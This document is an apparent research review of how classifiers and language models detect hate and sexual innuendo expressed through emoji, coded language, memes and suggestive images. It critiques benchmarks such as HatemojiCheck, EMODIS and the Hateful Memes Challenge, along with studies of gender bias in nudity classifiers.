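Several recent evaluations come close to measuring how well classifiers detect hate expressed with emoji, but none does. A May 2025 version of GuardBench's public leaderboard listed results for each collection as "coming soon". IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that four Granite Guardian models scored 85% or 86% across all 40 collections. A model could reach that score and still fail on the emoji items, because they make up only one of the collections.

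*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* compares 14 guards on more than 79,000 samples from four collections, but not the Hatemoji ones. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI products, compares guards on three text-only collections. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tests four current language models, including DeepSeek Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, on HateCheck, the older test without emoji.

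There is even less evidence for other languages. Das and colleagues tested ChatGPT on written hate in 11 languages but on emoji only in English. Bassani and Sanchez included their emoji collection when they machine-translated prompts into German, French, Italian and Spanish, but they report only one combined score per language, and the emoji items make up about 2% of the roughly 31,000 prompts. Translation also changes only the words, so it can't add the emoji codes that German or Spanish speakers have developed themselves.

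### What a high score would and wouldn't mean

Kirk and colleagues describe HatemojiCheck as a minimum standard. A classifier that fails on its short, clear statements has a definite weakness, but one that passes may still fail on longer or subtler messages. The test is most useful for finding faults before a system goes into use. For example, it showed that Perspective failed to recognize emoji that stood for groups.

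The results are less precise than the number of statements suggests. The 300 threats, for instance, come from only ten templates. If the wording of one template causes a model to misclassify all 30 of its statements, the model's accuracy on threats falls by ten percentage points. Small differences between models may therefore come from how they handle a few templates.

Both collections have also been online for years, and language models learn from web text, so a current model might have seen the statements, perhaps along with their labels. HatemojiBuild was published specifically for training. A very high score today could therefore reflect memory as well as skill. Testing models on new statements of the same kinds that researchers keep private would give a fairer result.

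HatemojiCheck also covers only part of the problem of coded meaning. Most of its emoji are used in nearly literal senses, such as a weapon in place of a violent verb or a rat in place of "vermin". A model can often infer these meanings from the emoji's name and the rest of the sentence. Some uses are less literal, such as a person in a turban standing for Muslims, but the test has only 36 emoji and covers neither sexual meanings nor the changing codes of extremist groups.

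Error rates on HatemojiCheck don't carry over to live posts. The final retrained model caught 89.6% of the hateful statements and flagged 18% of the non-hateful ones. On a platform where 2.7% of posts are harmful, as in the Bluesky sample, only about 12% of its flags would be correct at those rates. The researchers wrote the harmless statements to resemble hate, but most ordinary posts look nothing like it, so the model's real precision would probably be higher, by an amount that can't be measured with HatemojiCheck.

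Emoji play more varied roles in real tweets than in template sentences, where they often stand in for a word the sentence needs. For *The Hidden Language of Harm*, Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) collected 9,285 offensive tweets from 2019 and had GPT-4 label the role of each emoji. Few emoji were offensive in themselves. Most strengthened the offense, softened it or had nothing to do with it.

In Zhou and colleagues' study, a text classifier picked out the candidate tweets before GPT-4 confirmed them, so the sample may be missing tweets whose offense lay in an emoji that the classifier misunderstood. The study also used a broad definition of offense that includes swearing, and its labels came from language models. The results describe how emoji appear in tweets that such models already recognize as offensive, but can't show how many offensive tweets the models miss.

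A better test of live performance would have people familiar with the relevant communities label a random sample of posts containing emoji, with the surrounding conversation visible. HatemojiCheck presents every statement alone, so it doesn't include cases like the rat and devil emoji that users posted under a Jewish family's New Year photo.

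## Can models tell from context which sense is meant?

HatemojiCheck gives a classifier one statement at a time, so it can't show whether a model reads an emoji differently when the conversation changes. Huang and colleagues built EMODIS, which the peach example comes from, to test this. People chose the intended sense about nine times in ten, and GPT-4 about three times in four. Newer models have also missed a lot of coded language in other tests. Research on sexual emoji is scarce. Even a model that reads an emoji correctly may misjudge whether the message breaks a rule.

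### How EMODIS works

EMODIS contains 1,000 sentences with an ambiguous emoji. For each sentence, Huang and colleagues wrote a question and two short contexts that lead to different answers. In one example, a woman posts a bomb emoji after an announcement. In one context the news was shocking, so the emoji means surprising news, and in the other the discussion was about military action, so it means an actual bomb. The model receives one context at a time and answers in a word or short phrase, with no options to choose from.

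Three reviewers checked each item, and the researchers revised or dropped it if the emoji wasn't ambiguous on its own or if one of its contexts didn't make the meaning clear. Real messages give less clear context. In Miller and colleagues' 2017 experiment, the text of real tweets barely reduced disagreement over how positive an emoji was.

A model must know both senses and use the context to choose between them. Older software could look the senses up in a dictionary such as *EmojiNet* (Wijeratne, Balasuriya and colleagues, 2017), which lists 12,904 senses for 2,389 emoji, about five each, along with words associated with each sense. A program could compare those words with the rest of a message, but it couldn't choose a sense the dictionary lacked.

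EMODIS has two scores. Query-wise accuracy counts each answer separately, while pair-wise accuracy gives credit only if both answers in a pair are right. For N pairs, with r = 1 for a right answer and r = 0 for a wrong one,

query-wise accuracy = Σ<sub>i</sub> (r<sub>i1</sub> + r<sub>i2</sub>) / 2N

pair-wise accuracy = Σ<sub>i</sub> r<sub>i1</sub> r<sub>i2</sub> / N.

A model that ignored the context and always chose the emoji's most common sense would get one answer right in every pair, as long as that sense was one of the two. It would score 50% query-wise and 0% pair-wise. A classifier that receives only the peach sentence, without its context, can't do better.

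### What the scores show

The last column of this table is the square of the query-wise score. This is the pair-wise score to expect if mistakes on the two contexts were independent.

| | Query-wise | Pair-wise | Pair-wise if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.6% | 88.5% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4 | 75.2% | 58.8% | 56.6% |
| Ernie Bot 4.0 | 71.8% | 52.5% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 68.2% | 48.0% | 46.5% |
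| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.5% | 36.7% | 34.2% |
| Qwen-14B | 58.1% | 34.7% | 33.8% |
| LLaMA-7B | 38.2% | 13.5% | 14.6% |

Huang and colleagues interpret the gap between the two scores as a sign that many models sometimes guess correctly but "fail to switch answers when the context changes". The gap alone doesn't establish this, because GPT-4's pair-wise score is slightly higher than independent errors would produce, and the other models' scores are also close to what such errors would produce.

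Twice the difference between the two scores gives the share of pairs in which a model got exactly one answer right, which is 33% for GPT-4. GPT-4 got both answers wrong in another 8% of pairs, which wouldn't happen if its only fault were sticking to one of the two correct senses.

Some models may still stick to one sense, which lowers their pair-wise score. But if some pairs are harder than others, a model will tend to get both answers right or both wrong, which raises the score, so the two effects could cancel out.

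A more direct measure is how often a model's answer changes with the context. Huang and colleagues call this context awareness and report 96% for people and 41% for GPT-4. But GPT-4's figure can't be right as defined. GPT-4 got both answers right in 58.8% of pairs, and the correct answers in a pair always differ, so it must have changed its answer at least that often. Six of the nine models have the same problem. The researchers may have used a different sample or comparison method for this measure, but the published figures can't support their conclusion.

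They also measured how often an answer changed when they removed the context. A reader who always chose the right sense with context, and settled on one of the two senses without it, would change the answer half the time. People changed their answers 49% of the time, GPT-4 48% and LLaMA-7B 26%. On this measure, GPT-4 relied on context about as much as people did, though the problem with the first measure is a reason to be cautious about this one.

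The results also depend on what kind of context the model has to use:

| What the context concerns | People, pair-wise | GPT-4, pair-wise | Gemini 2.5, pair-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing and order of events | 88.3% | 64.5% | 63.1% |
| Topic | 92.7% | 58.9% | 48.3% |
| Cultural background | 84.9% | 59.3% | 55.1% |
| Social intent | 89.3% | 54.2% | 28.5% |

Social intent includes whether a gesture is sincere or dismissive, and friendly or patronizing. Gemini got exactly one answer right in 55% of these pairs, and its pair-wise score was slightly lower than it would be if its errors were independent. A failure to switch senses seems most plausible here. This weakness is worrying for moderation because the same emoji can be a joke between friends or an insult.

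Some direct evidence suggests that models prefer one sense. Huang and colleagues counted literal and figurative answers for the red lantern, performing arts and hourglass emoji, using questions where the literal sense was correct half the time. GPT-4 gave the literal sense in 35 of 82 answers, close to the correct 41, but LLaMA-7B gave it in only 11. The researchers write that models also default to the figurative sense of the peach, but they publish no counts.

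GPT-4 graded all the answers, including its own, but this doesn't seem to have raised its score. On a sample that people also graded, GPT-4 gave itself a pair-wise score of 59.6%, while the human graders gave it 60.1%. The age of the models is a bigger limitation, since GPT-4 dates from 2023 and several of the others were also old when Huang and colleagues published the final version in March 2026. There appear to be no published EMODIS scores for current models.

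### Coded language in Chinese reviews

Somewhat newer models have taken a different test, in which they had to detect that a text contained a code at all. For *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, released in January 2026, two researchers labelled 7,744 Chinese-language reviews from Google Maps and found 900 that contained coded language. They counted only meanings that the writer had disguised on purpose, often to hide a complaint. They then gave five models a definition and some examples, and asked whether each review contained a code:

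| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 67% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 69% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 43% |

Gemini found the most coded reviews, but a third of its flags were wrong. Qwen was right more often when it flagged a review, but missed more than half of the codes. Among four of the models, higher recall came with lower precision. Llama was the exception, with the worst precision and only the fourth-best recall.

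Coded reviews are much rarer in ordinary data than in the test set. The researchers found most of the 900 coded reviews by searching a large collection for known codes. An unfiltered set of 5,391 restaurant reviews contained only 19, or 0.35%. If the test covered all 7,744 reviews, Gemini wrongly flagged about 6% of the uncoded ones, and at the unfiltered rate only about 5% of its flags would be correct. The real share of correct flags would probably be higher, because the search also found some uncoded reviews that looked suspicious.

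Emoji were among the harder codes to classify. When DeepSeek was asked to name the kind of code in a review, its F1 was 0.42 for emoji, compared with 0.74 for reviews that were nonsense from start to finish, though only 48 reviews used emoji this way. One code uses emoji for "spicy chicken", which in Chinese sounds like "garbage". If a model misses this connection, the surrounding words alone won't help it much.

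The researchers also had models predict each review's star rating, first with the codes and then with the codes replaced by their plain meanings. GPT-5-mini's average squared error fell from 0.68 to 0.55, close to its 0.52 on reviews without codes, so not knowing the meanings seems to explain most of its extra error. DeepSeek's error rose slightly, from 0.80 to 0.82, so it must have had some other difficulty with these reviews.

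In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 on 800 of the same reviews, about half of them coded. Always answering "not coded" would have been right 51% of the time. Without a description of how codes work, DeepSeek was right 55% of the time, GPT-5.4 58% and Sonnet 72%. With descriptions of eleven ways to encode a meaning, these figures rose to 63%, 70% and 81%. The results show that instructions can make a large difference, but not whether newer models are better or worse, because the prompts differed from those in the original study.

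Firoozfar and colleagues also collected 2,000 English posts from TikTok and Bluesky. Two trained annotators found algospeak, which is words or symbols chosen to hide what a post means from automated moderation, in 45% of them. With the descriptions, GPT-5.4 detected 93% of the 72 posts that used emoji or other symbols as codes, compared with 83% without them. It did less well on the 128 posts with signs that keep their usual form but have acquired a new conventional meaning, which is closer to how the coded senses of many emoji work. It detected 71% of those posts with the descriptions and 56% without them.

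These recall figures may overstate how well the model did. A post could contain several codes, and it counted as detected even if the model had noticed a code other than the one in question. The descriptions also made GPT-5.4 more likely to mark expressions as coded. Its recall in picking out the exact words or symbols rose from 48% to 62%, but its precision fell from 79% to 71%.

### Tests of sexual innuendo

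No published test appears to measure whether current models can tell sexual uses of emoji from literal ones. EMODIS includes the peach emoji but gives no separate score for it. Tests of innuendo in words are also scarce.

One small test covers Spanish-language reggaeton and trap songs, which often use slang and double meanings for sex. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sexually Explicit Content*, Zamacola Sánchez de Lamadrid and Garrido-Merchán (2026) trained a GPT model on 100 songs, half of which an expert had labelled explicit. After a round of corrections, they tested it on 30 songs. It classified 87% correctly, missing 4 of the 15 explicit songs and flagging no harmless ones.

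In a separate comparison on about 50 songs, the trained model's labels matched the expert's for 59.2% of songs, against 55.1% for standard ChatGPT. These percentages correspond to 29 and 27 songs out of 49. The researchers conclude that the training made the model more sensitive to implied sexual references, but a difference of two songs could easily be chance. The explicit songs also include direct descriptions of sex, so a model could label a song correctly without interpreting any of its innuendo.

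Related tests cover slang and euphemism more generally. *The Multilingual Euphemism Benchmark* (2026) collects examples in seven languages and provides baseline scores for a small model, GPT-5-nano. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) tested whether models could define queer slang. Their answers were often accurate, and extra framing in the prompt helped, but every model scored below the human benchmark. Defining a term on request is easier than noticing it in a message, because the question shows that the term has a special meaning.

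### What context a moderator needs

Each context in EMODIS is about a sentence long and contains the fact that settles the emoji's meaning. A moderator would have to find that fact in a long conversation or outside it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the speaker's identity, emotional tone, and information from pictures or sound.

| Context | What it can settle | What a classifier usually receives |
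|---|---|---|
| Earlier messages | Whether a peach continues a conversation about fruit or a flirtation | Often only the current message; a chatbot guard typically gets the prompt and answer |
| The post being answered | Whom a rat emoji is insulting | Often nothing |
| The accounts involved | The users' ages, their relationship, and whether one has asked the other to stop | Usually nothing, though the platform may have some of this information |
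| Current events | Whether colored squares refer to a flag in a recent video | Whatever its training data or written policy happens to cover |

*Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) reports that most systems for detecting toxicity or hate speech still judge comments in isolation, often without the comment being answered. But some researchers combine emoji with the surrounding conversation to detect harmful content, including Hu, Byrne and colleagues (2026) in *Harnessing Synergy in Context and Emoji for Joint Detection*.

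A platform could add the missing context to the text it sends to a guard model, but a classifier trained on isolated comments has had little chance to learn how to use it. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) notes that training collections often lack the preceding comment and the speaker's identity.

Members of a community also share background knowledge that may not appear in the conversation. *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (Ochieng, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) studied WhatsApp messages from health groups for young people in Nairobi, who mixed English, Swahili and local slang. Two young Kenyan annotators agreed on whether a message was positive, negative or neutral in all but 76 of 6,197 cases. Even people who know the community well can disagree about tone, as these two did over a teasing message with laughing emoji, which one read as ridicule and the other as amusement.

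### Whether more context helps

People change their judgments when they see more of a conversation. Suvarna and colleagues asked people to rate posts about eight groups, such as Muslims, women and Black people, first alone and then with a comment before and after, both written by GPT-4o. For some groups the context made more posts seem toxic, and for others it made more seem harmless.

Existing moderation tools matched the ratings of people from the group concerned on 63.6% of all the posts and 59.6% of those with context. About 40% of the posts were toxic, so labelling every post harmless would have been about as accurate. Context may not have lowered the tools' accuracy, because the two figures cover different sets of posts. Suvarna and colleagues cite earlier studies in which real conversational context improved hate speech detection.

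*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared language models with human raters on news comments. When raters saw each comment alone, they were 2.48 times as likely to rate a reply as toxic if it answered a toxic comment rather than a harmless one. The ratio rose to 3.36 when they also saw the parent comment. For all seven language models, adding the parent comment lowered the ratio.

The models also mistook second-person words for a sign of toxicity. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the reply "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Across 1.25 million comments, it flagged 12% of harmless comments without a "you" and 51% of harmless comments with at least four second-person words. As a result, it wrongly found that toxicity increased further down a thread, where people address each other more often. Showing it the parent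 comment made that error larger. Yue and Vance's work isn't about emoji, but a model could make the same mistake with a peach emoji, flagging it even when the conversation shows that it's harmless.

### Reading a message and judging it

EMODIS tests only whether a model can tell what an emoji means, so a model gets full marks for answering that the peach means buttocks. A moderator also has to decide whether the message breaks a rule. A peach that is acceptable between two flirting adults may be harassment if the recipient has already asked the sender to stop. The emoji has the same sexual sense in both cases, so the moderator needs information about the people and their relationship to tell them apart.

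An emoji with no hidden meaning can raise the same problem. Zhou and colleagues found that the smiling face with heart eyes was common in offensive tweets with sexual content. It usually expresses attraction or affection, and it can do so even in a message that harasses someone, so recognizing the feeling isn't enough to tell whether the recipient welcomed it.

A hidden meaning isn't evidence of harm. Firoozfar and colleagues point out that marginalized people use coded language to discuss sensitive subjects, and that the same techniques can help people evade moderation. They suggest using a model to screen for coded language first, then having another model or a person assess the intent, target and possible harm. They haven't tested such a system, and they warn against automatically removing posts just because a model has found a code.

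Some tests are designed to separate wording from harm. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) includes a collection of posts about drugs, sex and self-harm because some use explicit language without clear harmful intent. A similar test for emoji could ask what the emoji in each message means and whether the message breaks a stated rule. It could then change only the rule or the recipient's age. A model that gave the same verdict every time would fail the second question even if it had identified the emoji's meaning correctly.

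## Suggestive pictures and combinations of image and text

Visual innuendo is a picture, or a picture with text, that suggests something sexual or hateful without showing or stating it. Models from 2025 and 2026 still make many mistakes on hateful memes, and little is known about how often they miss sexual innuendo in pictures. There is better evidence that classifiers wrongly treat ordinary photos, particularly of women, as sexual.

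### Three kinds of visual innuendo

A photo of fruit can be suggestive in the same way as the peach emoji. *ICM-Assistant* (2024), a paper on models that explain their moderation decisions, includes a picture of a cherry and some oranges with slices cut out. The paper gives the conclusion "Sexy" for this picture, presumably because of what the fruit resembles.

An image can also be suggestive when the person in it is dressed or mostly dressed. Bluesky's "sexual" label covers posts that imply sexual intent through a pose, the context or partial nudity. *SafeVision* (2025), a paper on an image guard, gives a longer definition of a "Sexy" class, which includes close-ups of the groin or buttocks, very small swimsuits, and clothed people who appear to be having sex. Nearly every item in that definition describes a body or a sexual act. Only the general items about images that suggest sex could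 cover the oranges.

A harmless picture and a harmless caption can be offensive when combined. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "love the way you smell today" written over a photo of a skunk. With a photo of roses, the same words are a compliment. Adding a monkey emoji to a video of Black people can similarly make the video an insult.

### What each type of model can pick up

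Early nudity filters flagged a picture if too many of its pixels were skin-colored, so they wrongly flagged some pictures of people in bikinis. Modern nudity detectors learn from labelled pictures instead. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested one that scores each picture in five categories: "sexy", neutral, porn, hentai and drawings. ("NSFW" means "not safe for work".) It flags a picture only if the porn score is above 0.7, so a picture could score highly as "sexy" and still pass.

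Majumdar and colleagues describe Bluesky's more detailed system, which gets 128 scores for each picture from the moderation company Hive and converts them into labels with fixed rules. A score of at least 0.90 for sexual activity triggers the label "porn". Visible underwear can trigger "sexual" without any score for sexual intent. Rules like these detect things that often accompany sexual suggestion but also appear in a catalog photo of underwear.

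An image-text matching model compares a picture with written phrases. The best known is CLIP, which represents pictures and texts as vectors and gives similar vectors to those that belong together. Leu and colleagues tested a filter that uses CLIP to compare each picture with 17 phrases. For phrase k it computes

s<sub>k</sub> = cos(v, t<sub>k</sub>),

where v is the picture's vector and t<sub>k</sub> is the phrase's. If any of the 17 results exceeds a threshold, the filter flags the picture. This method came with the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5, where it replaced flagged pictures with black ones. Its developers haven't disclosed the phrases. The filter could flag the oranges only if CLIP had learned to place such pictures near one of them.

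A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images as input. It can process a caption, a picture and a written rule together, so it is the only one of these models designed to interpret them in combination. *VModA* (2025) splits the task into steps. The system first describes separately the text in the picture, the objects and people, the people's state, and the picture's meaning. It then uses a final prompt to check whether the described content breaks a given rule. If the description of the meaning mentions only fresh fruit, the last step cannot recover the innuendo.

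| | Nudity detector | Image-text matching | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit that resembles body parts | Unlikely, unless it trained on such pictures | Only if the picture's vector is close to a listed phrase | Possible, if it makes the connection |
| Clothed person in a suggestive pose | Partly, through cues such as underwear | Possible, if a phrase describes the pose | Possible, but the rule requires judgment |
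| Harmless picture with a harmless caption | No, because it doesn't receive the caption | Not by comparing the picture with fixed phrases | Possible, if it knows the insult |

### The Hateful Memes Challenge

Facebook's AI researchers built the best-known test of pictures combined with text in 2020. They started with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States and narrowed them down to about 46,000 candidate memes. They then rebuilt memes with stock photos so they could legally share them. Trained annotators rated each meme as hateful or not. The final collection has 10,000 memes.

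For each hateful meme, annotators looked for a small change that would make it harmless. They could replace the picture, as with the roses, or the text. For example, a caption saying that skunks have a particular smell is harmless over the same skunk photo. These lookalikes, called "benign confounders", serve the same purpose as the contrast pairs in HatemojiCheck.

In the test set, 40% of the memes are hateful only through the combination of picture and text, and 10% are hateful because of one part alone. Another 20% are harmless lookalikes with a new picture, 20% are harmless lookalikes with new text, and 10% are other harmless memes. If the hateful original of every lookalike is also in the test set, a model that reads only the text must give the original and the version with a new picture the same label, so it would get at least 20% of the test wrong. The same limit applies to a model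 that receives only the picture.

The models of 2020 didn't come close to that limit:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Best model using only the picture | 52.7% |
| Model using only the text | 62.8% |
| Best model using both | 69.5% |
| Trained people | 84.7% |

Adding the picture improved accuracy by less than seven points over text alone. Das, Wahi and Li (2020), in *Detecting Hate Speech in multi-modal Memes*, also found that most of the combined models relied more on the text. They pointed out that many of the harmless lookalikes in the test have captions that just describe the picture, like the one about skunks. A model could therefore learn that descriptive captions are usually harmless without understanding why the original was an insult.

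Facebook also ran a competition with a new set of test memes. *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020) describes the entry that came third among 3,173 participants. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) describes the fourth-placed entry, which combined several models and reached an AUROC of 80.5%. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a random hateful meme a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. The best of Facebook's original models had scored 75.4% on the earlier test set. There don't seem to be published results on these memes for models from 2025 or 2026, and newer models may have been trained on the memes.

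The challenge can't show how well any model detects sexual innuendo, because annotators removed every meme with adult sexual content or nudity before building the collection. Recognizing why a skunk is insulting also takes different knowledge from recognizing that a cut orange resembles a body part.

### Newer tests on memes and posts

A moderation model that accepts pictures doesn't necessarily apply every category to them. AlDahoul and Zaki (2025), in *Detecting Hope, Hate, and Emotion in Arabic Textual Speech and Multi-modal Memes*, tested several models on 606 Arabic memes. They report averages over the hateful and harmless memes, from which it is possible to work out the counts:

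| Model | Hateful memes caught, of 154 | Harmless memes flagged, of 452 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 19 (12%) | 30 (7%) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 77 (50%) | 96 (21%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85 (55%) | 57 (13%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 109 (71%) | 172 (38%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, retrained on similar memes | 89 (58%) | 36 (8%) |

Labelling every meme harmless would have been right 75% of the time, more often than OpenAI's service, Llama Guard 4 or the original Gemini model was. OpenAI's service was at a disadvantage because its hate categories covered only text. Retraining Gemini removed most of its false positives but also made it miss more hateful memes.

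The prompt also had a large effect. With a long prompt that asked it to flag anything derogatory, even if it was meant as a joke, GPT-4o-mini caught 79% of the hateful memes and flagged 27% of the harmless ones. With a short prompt that asked for "hate or no hate", it caught 43% and flagged 4%. The table's results for GPT-4o-mini come from a third prompt, which listed things not to flag, while those for the original Gemini come from the long prompt. Part of the difference between the two models therefore comes from their prompts.

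Majumdar and colleagues' Bluesky posts provide a test of newer models on a wider range of harms. Besides the random sample, they collected 1,000 posts that resembled ones Bluesky had moderated but had no moderation label themselves. People judged 34.6% of these to be unsafe. Another 1,000 posts came from verified organizations such as news outlets, universities and governments, and people judged all of them safe. These are the approximate error rates with Bluesky's policy in the prompt:

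| Model | Unsafe lookalike posts missed | Safe lookalike posts flagged | Organizations' posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13% | 12% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 | 12% | 16% | 0% |
| Llama 4 | 7% | 26% | 2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 48% | 14% | 4% |
| Shieldstral | 4% | 48% | 7% |

The second column is calculated from the published precision and recall. Llama Guard 4 missed nearly half of the unsafe posts, and Shieldstral flagged nearly half of the safe ones. General-purpose models balanced these two kinds of error better. When Llama Guard 4 used its own categories instead of Bluesky's policy, it flagged 15% of the organizations' posts, so a guard can make many mistakes even on material that few people would consider risky.

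These results cover text and pictures in ordinary posts, but not specifically posts that are offensive only when the two are combined. As with Shieldstral's training labels, annotators marked a post unsafe if its text or its picture broke a rule on its own, so a post that offended only through the combination could have been marked safe. The researchers also judged posts without the surrounding conversation.

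### The gap in testing sexual suggestion

The Bluesky study includes sexually suggestive posts but doesn't report how many each model missed, so its evidence on them is indirect. When Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 disagreed about adult content, Gemma often chose "sexual" where Qwen chose the more serious label "porn". Two of the researchers reviewed these disagreements and preferred Gemma's decision in 89% of them. Both labels count as unsafe, so a score based only on safe and unsafe posts would hide this difference, which matters to a platform that blurs suggestive pictures but removes pornography.

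Examples of sexual posts can also lead a model to label other posts "sexual" by mistake. The researchers gave models ten earlier posts for each label along with the post to judge. An older Gemma model wrongly labelled 30 of the 1,000 random posts "sexual" when given typical examples, and 176 when given the examples most similar to each post. The researchers suggest that similar examples encouraged several models to react to superficial cues. For instance, the examples selected for a picture of a person on a beach could include moderated pictures of people on beaches.

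A model may also give no judgement because its own safety filter blocks the request. In the tests with examples, Gemini 3.5's filter blocked up to 11.4% of requests about posts that Bluesky had moderated. Posts labelled "sexual" made up the largest share of these refusals (18%), possibly because the examples were more explicit than the posts themselves. A platform would need another model or a person to judge the posts that the filter blocked.

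There seems to be no published error rate for pictures of objects that resemble body parts. *ICM-Assistant* gives a single example, cut oranges, and *VModA* includes a step for describing what a picture means, but that step doesn't measure accuracy. This leaves visual metaphor largely untested in moderation. A useful test could pair suggestive arrangements of fruit with ordinary ones and show each photo with a flirtatious caption and with a cooking caption. It would have to report misses and false positives separately, because a model that flagged every picture of fruit would catch all the innuendo but also flag the harmless pictures.

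### Ordinary pictures scored as "racy"

Some companies sell tools that score how sexually suggestive, or "racy", a picture is. For The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), two journalists ran hundreds of photos through tools from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The photos included men and women in underwear, people exercising, and medical pictures with partial nudity. The tools often scored women as more suggestive than men in comparable photos.

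Microsoft's tool gave a picture of two women in underwear a raciness score of 96%, and a picture of two men in underwear 14%. Tools from Google, Microsoft and Amazon also misjudged a US National Cancer Institute photo demonstrating a breast examination. Google's gave it the highest possible score for raciness, Microsoft's classified it as "explicitly sexual" with 82% confidence, and Amazon's labelled it "explicit nudity". Microsoft's tool also classified a picture of a pregnant belly as sexually suggestive, with 90% confidence. Some artistic photos by Bec Wood, who photographs pregnancy and breastfeeding, got labels ranging from racy to explicitly sexual.

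In the clearest test, Microsoft's tool rated photos of one of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro, for raciness. He scored below 22% in long pants with a bare chest, 97% when he put on a bra, and 99% when the bra was next to him. The tool was apparently reacting to the bra rather than to the amount of bare skin.

The evidence that such scores reduce a post's audience is weaker. On LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, the picture of the women in underwear got 8 views in an hour and the picture of the men got 655. LinkedIn didn't confirm that raciness scores caused the difference, and two posts are too few to rule out other explanations. The Guardian also chose its own photos and didn't publish overall error rates. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer said the company's initial results didn't suggest a higher false positive rate for women. Google said it was continuing to improve its classifiers,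 and Amazon said its tool only returned labels and didn't decide what was appropriate.

Later research with much larger samples also found bias in other classifiers. Leu and colleagues tested three classifiers on more than 22,000 photos of people from two public collections, treating all the photos as safe. All three classifiers flagged photos of women more often than photos of men. The largest gap, 17.9 percentage points, was for a classifier built on CLIP, which flagged 7.5% of all the pictures in one collection. If both figures cover the same photos, it flagged about 19% of the pictures of women and 1% of those of men. The same classifier flagged only one of 11,685 pictures without people.

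Most of the wrongly flagged women were doing ordinary things such as playing sports, eating or posing. The classifiers also flagged people with lighter skin and younger people more often. The collection with the largest gap came from a loosely filtered web search, so it may contain some pictures that really are suggestive. If more of those show women, part of the gap would reflect the pictures rather than the classifiers. But a smaller gap also appeared in the other collection. Leu and colleagues didn't measure how much unsafe material the classifiers missed.

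Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, measured both kinds of mistake, though for nudity rather than suggestion. They ran three detectors on art that social media platforms had censored, on nudes from the online collection WikiArt, and on pornography from Reddit. The table shows the share of pictures that each detector flagged:

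| Detector | Censored art (143) | WikiArt nudes (3,173) | Pornography (3,043) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

Private Detector flagged the least art but missed 28% of the pornography. NudeNet missed only 4% and flagged nearly as few of the WikiArt nudes, so reducing false positives doesn't always mean missing much more pornography. The censored works are unusually difficult because platforms had already objected to them. Only 5 of these 143 works triggered all three detectors, which suggests that whether an artist's work is flagged depends heavily on the detector.

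Two of the three detectors also flagged a significantly higher share of female nudes than male nudes on WikiArt, but the gaps were only about three percentage points. Of the 81 pictures that all three flagged, 93% showed a woman, but even an unbiased detector would flag mostly women because the collection has about four times as many female nudes as male ones.

Newer models haven't eliminated the gender gap. In *Architecture Matters*, Zawadzka and Głomb (2026) compared older classifiers with vision-language models on photos from one of the collections Leu and colleagues used. Two models were stricter with pictures of men, and two removed more pictures of women. Models that explained their decisions weren't consistently less biased. *What counts as harm* (2026), a feminist study of visual moderation services, criticizes the technology for treating pornography as legitimate entertainment by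 default. Reducing false positives on pictures of women wouldn't answer that criticism.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the Guardian's tests on the current Google, Microsoft and Amazon tools, so it is unclear whether these tools still give a bra a higher score than a bare chest.

### Memes that need cultural knowledge

People and models can recognize everything in a meme and still miss its meaning. *MEMEBRIDGE* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected memes from Americans, together with explanations of what they meant. The instructions gave "Netflix and chill" as an example. Many Americans understand it as an invitation to have sex, but someone from elsewhere might think it only means watching a film.

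The researchers kept 621 memes and showed each to two of 63 Chinese participants. For each meme, participants chose among three explanations. One was correct, one was a misunderstanding that an American had predicted, and one was a wrong explanation written by GPT-4. They chose the correct explanation 58.8% of the time, where guessing would give about 33%. Four models took the same test:

| | Correct explanation | Correct sentiment |
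|---|---|---|
| Chinese participants | 58.8% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 68.8% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 55.2% | 35.3% |
| GLM-4V | 52.8% | 37.7% |

GPT-4o did better than the Chinese participants but still chose a wrong explanation for about one meme in four. These models are now old, and the test offered the right answer as an option, whereas a moderation model usually has to produce an interpretation itself.

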